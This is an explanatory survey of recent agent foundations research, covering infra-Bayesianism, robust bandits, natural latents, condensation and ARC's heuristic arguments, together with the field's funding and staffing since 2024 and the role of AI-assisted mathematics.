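Garrabrant returned to the subject with Sam Eisenstat and others in *Factored space models* (Garrabrant, Wache et al., 2024). The standard theorem about Pearl's diagrams can fail when some variables completely determine others, as the energies of the particles in a gas determine its temperature. Garrabrant and his colleagues proved a version that still holds in such cases. They were interested in using it to understand neural networks but did not develop this.

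### Infra-Bayesianism

Kosoy's learning-theoretic agenda studies what an agent with limited computing power can learn, and what anyone can prove about its behavior. Since an embedded agent can't hold a complete description of its world, Kosoy and Appel allow a hypothesis to describe only part of it. Each hypothesis is a set of probability distributions, and the agent judges each action by the worst distribution in the set.

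Suppose an agent knows only that a coin has between a 40% and a 70% chance of landing heads. It can choose a bet that pays $10 on heads, a bet that pays $10 on tails, or $5 for certain:

| Option | Value if heads has a 40% chance | Value if heads has a 70% chance | Worst case | Value at 55% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $10 on heads | $4 | $7 | $4 | $5.50 |
| $10 on tails | $6 | $3 | $3 | $4.50 |
| $5 for certain | $5 | $5 | $5 | $5 |

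A Bayesian who assigns heads a 55% chance bets on heads, while an infra-Bayesian agent takes the $5 because it values the two bets at only $4 and $3 separately. It values them at $10 together, since together they pay $10 however the coin lands. The rule is useful only if the hypotheses exclude enough possibilities. If the chance of heads could be anything from 0 to 100%, the agent would value each bet at nothing.

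The theory also changes how an agent learns. A Bayesian agent ignores possibilities it has ruled out, but an infra-Bayesian agent keeps a record of the value it would have received in them, so that its later choices still fit the plan it would have made at the start. Dai wanted the same consistency from updateless decision theory.

Much of the recent work concerns "bandits", problems in which a learner repeatedly chooses among options with unknown rewards, like a gambler facing a row of slot machines. In Kosoy (2024), *Imprecise Multi-Armed Bandits*, a master's thesis, each option has a set of possible distributions, and on every round an adversary picks one of them. The learner's regret after *T* rounds is how far its total reward falls short of what it could have guaranteed itself by knowing the true hypothesis *h*\*:

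$$R_T = T\,V^* - E\Big[\sum_{t=1}^{T} r_t\Big], \qquad V^* = \max_x \min_{P \in h^*(x)} E_P[r]$$

Here *x* is an option and *r* is the reward. Kosoy found a learner whose regret, or total shortfall, grows roughly with the square root of the number of rounds *T* for a large class of these problems. If it plays 100 times as many rounds, its regret grows about tenfold, so its average shortfall per round drops to about a tenth.

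She had no guarantee that a computcould run this learner in a reasonable time. In *On the Computational Tractability of Robust Bandits*, Kosoy and Pathak (2026) found a special case with an efficient learner. In a simpler, slower version of their method, the learner keeps a rough estimate of the set of average outcomes possible for each option. It tries the option with the best worst case and enlarges the set when the results don't fit. It never has to learn about things the adversary could do but doesn't. Several slightly more general problems are NP-hard, so they almost certainly have no efficient learner. Kosoy and Pathak call their result a small step toward alignment.

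*Regret Bounds for Robust Online Decision Making* (Appel and Kosoy, 2025) had already extended a very general theory of regret to this setting. The paper's algorithm forms beliefs from hypotheses that bet against each other, much as a logical inductor does. Kosoy found it encouraging that two theories that grew out of thinking about logical uncertainty fit together. This fit is some evidence that both theories are on the right track, but it is weaker evidence than the agreement between Turing's and Church's definitions of computation, because the people behind both theories worked closely with MIRI.

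The first program to implement infra-Bayesianism for reinforcement learning appeared in May 2026. Aryal, Banerjee and colleagues tested it in *Infra-Bayesian Reinforcement Learning Agents Outperform Classical RL For Worst-Case Robustness* (2026), using very small problems in which nothing carries over from one round to the next. The agent, which is designed to guard against the worst case, had lower worst-case regret than ordinary learning agents. It also took one box in Newcomb's problem.

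### Would an AI share people's concepts?

The 2014 agenda included the problem of how an agent could keep a goal about diamonds after changing its theory of matter. John Wentworth, an independent researcher, studied a more general version of the problem using what he called natural abstractions. He suspected that very different minds would arrive at many of the same concepts because the world makes those concepts useful. If so, people would have a better chance of describing their goals to an AI in terms it also uses.

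In *Natural Latents* (2025), Wentworth and Lorell consider two agents that make the same predictions but explain them with different hidden variables. They ask when one agent's variable is sure to be a function of the other's. A "natural latent" has two properties, which can be illustrated with two agents, Alice and Bob, who both have two long records of tosses of a biased coin.

- **Mediation:** Once someone knows the bias, one record says nothing more about the other.
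- **Redundancy:** Either record alone is enough to work out the bias, at least very nearly.

If Alice's variable is redundant and Bob's mediates, then Bob's variable determines Alice's. Alice can calculate hers from either record and get the same answer. But the two records are independent given Bob's variable, so they couldn't always agree on that answer unless Bob's variable already fixed it. Wentworth and Lorell show that this kind of result still holds when the conditions are only approximately met, and that without further assumptions no more general conditions would guarantee a translation.

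The theorem assumes that the agents make the same predictions. An AI much better than people at prediction would not meet this condition exactly. The theorem also does not show that the concepts people care about most, such as fairness, are natural latents.

Eisenstat's theory of condensation, which he published in 2025, has similar aims. *Condensation* (Demski 2025) explains it with an information desk whose clerks look up answers in notebooks. Each notebook has labels for the questions it helps answer. A clerk has to fetch every notebook with a relevant label, and the goal is to fetch as few pages as possible.

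Suppose one question is about fluids and another about animal populations. Each needs 10 pages of its own, and both need the same 6 pages on differential equations:

| Arrangement | Pages for one question | Pages for both |
|---|---|---|
| Everything in one notebook | 26 | 26 |
| Two notebooks that repeat the shared pages | 16 | 32 |
| Three notebooks, one for the shared pages | 16 | 26 |

The third arrangement, which makes differential equations a separate concept, is best. Ordinary compression minimises only the total length, which can produce an unreadable jumble. Eisenstat proved that two people who organise the same information nearly as well as possible will have roughly matching concepts and can translate between them. Condensation also includes details that matter to only one question, which natural latents leave out. *A summary of Condensation* (Gillen and Chiang, 2026) compares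 the two theories, starting from the worry that any way of dividing a model of the world into concepts may be arbitrary.

The main difficulty is showing that interesting data can be organised this well. In *Research directions in condensation* (2026), Eisenstat gives an example with biased dice but calls for less artificial ones. Even a random walk, in which a point repeatedly steps up or down by chance, is difficult because two people can divide it into stretches at different places. Each of one person's variables then corresponds to a few of the other's instead of exactly one. Eisenstat thinks the theory can be extended to such cases, perhaps with weaker conclusions.

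### Heuristic arguments and theories of deep learning

Paul Christiano founded the Alignment Research Center (ARC), where theoretical researchers look for heuristic arguments, which fall between proofs and guesses. Suppose a neural network does something disastrous only when two internal conditions hold at once, and each holds on one input in 10,000. A researcher making a heuristic argument would assume the conditions are independent and estimate that the disaster happens on one input in 100 million, so a million random tests might well miss it. The researcher would revise the estimate given a reason to doubt independence, for instance that the same unusual inputs trigger both conditions.

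ARC wants an algorithm that can reason this way. With *G*(*Y* | π) for its estimate of a quantity *Y* given an argument π, *Towards a Law of Iterated Expectations for Heuristic Estimators* proposes that the algorithm should not be able to predict its own errors:

$$G\big(Y - G(Y \mid \pi)\,\big|\,\pi\big) = 0$$

An estimator that expects its estimate to be 3 too low should already have added 3. This principle proved hard to turn into a full definition, and no estimator had been found that behaved as ARC wanted. According to Resolution, a new research organisation, the work had by 2026 produced conjectures that complexity theorists could try to prove without studying alignment.

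Two other theories are harder to classify. Singular learning theory studies how the geometry of a learning problem affects which solutions training finds. Computational mechanics, which began in physics, studies what a system must remember about the past to predict the future. Resolution groups both under learning theory and puts agent foundations under game theory. But one participant in the discussion of MIRI's decision to part with its team, who expected little from MIRI's own approach, counted both as promising agent foundations research. They belong to the field only in the broad sense, and only to the extent that they help explain how a trained network comes to pursue goals. They have the advantage that researchers can test them on existing networks.

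### Money and people since 2024

The former MIRI team had no shared employer at first. The Agent Foundations Field Network (AFFINE) applied for funding on behalf of several members but received relatively little, so the researchers mostly looked for funding separately. They kept working, and their publications included work on factored space models and condensation, as well as *Understanding Trust*, which is about agents that approve their successors.

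Kosoy's group, CORAL, was also small. Kosoy reported that she and Appel had spent about $400,000 in a year, with funding from sources including the British government's research agency ARIA, the Survival and Flourishing Fund and MIRI. She sought money on the funding site Manifund to hire a third researcher but raised nothing. Vinayak Pathak nevertheless listed CORAL as his affiliation in October 2026. *Ambiguous Online Learning* (2025), another of Kosoy's papers, also lists MIRI among its funders, so MIRI was still paying for some of this theory after its own team had left.

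Much larger sums then became available for alignment research in general. The British government's AI Security Institute (UK AISI) raised £27 million for its Alignment Project, including £5.6 million from OpenAI, and chose 60 recipients from more than 800 applications. According to OpenAI's *Advancing independent research on AI alignment*, grants usually range from £50,000 to £1 million. They cover subjects ranging from cognitive science to cryptography, so the total does not show how much support went to agent foundations.

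The biggest change for the former MIRI team came in 2026, when Demski, Eisenstat and Garrabrant joined Resolution, along with Jeremy Gillen and Kaarel Hänni. Geoffrey Irving, formerly UK AISI's chief scientist, and the mathematician Daniel Murfet had helped start Resolution, which was originally called Sequent. According to Resolution's *Announcing our $160M grant from Coefficient Giving*, $108 million of the grant is guaranteed and the other $52 million depends on hiring and computing needs. Coefficient Giving was formerly called Open Philanthropy. The guaranteed part is more than 13 times what MIRI expected to spend in 2026, though agent foundations is only one of Resolution's subjects.

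In *Resolution has a new Agent Foundations team*, Gillen lists three current projects: understanding concepts, which builds on condensation; trust and legitimacy; and better foundations for game theory. The team plans to add experienced researchers soon and junior ones later.

Nobody seems to have published a count of people in the field. Resolution's team, CORAL, and Wentworth and Lorell add up to about ten people. Including AIXI Labs, Dovetail and independent researchers, probably a few dozen people work mainly on agent foundations. More are interested: AFFINE's month-long seminar in 2026 had 30 participants, and Manifund's *AFFINE event prep* describes plans for another in January, followed by a fellowship and eventually a research hub.

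### Does AI mathematics make the theory more useful?

AI systems have helped with some of this work. AI agents wrote most of the computer-checked proofs in Duclaux and colleagues' work on programs that read each other's code. Demski told AFFINE that with Claude 4.8 he felt he could "just keep going and keep making progress" in a new way.

AI systems can now do research mathematics and run experiments, and Irving, Murfet and their colleagues at Resolution argue that this makes theory more valuable. An early example that impressed them was the disproof of Erdős's unit distance conjecture. The difficulty is telling real progress on alignment from work that only looks good. With a theory, researchers can check an idea both by trying to prove it and by testing its predictions, so they can let AI systems pursue many more ideas at once. Irving and his colleagues admit that their theorems will describe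 simplified systems, so even a formal proof will not settle how a real one behaves.

The argument works best for questions that somebody has already stated precisely. Irving and his colleagues suggest that choosing good definitions may be the hardest part of mathematics. AFFINE expects AI to remain relatively weak at this, so progress would depend on people who can find the right questions. On this view, the old work of turning vague worries into mathematics has become more important, because AI can take over sooner once it is done. A slow supply of new concepts would still delay the rest of the research.

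There is also a strong case that deep learning has advanced without this research. Irving and his colleagues themselves write that no nonprofit working on alignment theory has yet affected how the most advanced deep learning works. They think that doing so within two or three years would be immensely difficult and that superintelligence may arrive in the next few years. They hope to make more modest use of ideas from agent foundations by combining them with methods for training language models.

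Gillen is more doubtful, and thinks his team's work, like most AI safety work, is unlikely to be very useful if superintelligence comes soon. He isn't sure how much AI will speed up the work, and before joining he worried that Resolution's efforts to automate research might also make AI more capable. He considers delaying or stopping the race to superintelligence a higher priority than technical safety research, including his own.
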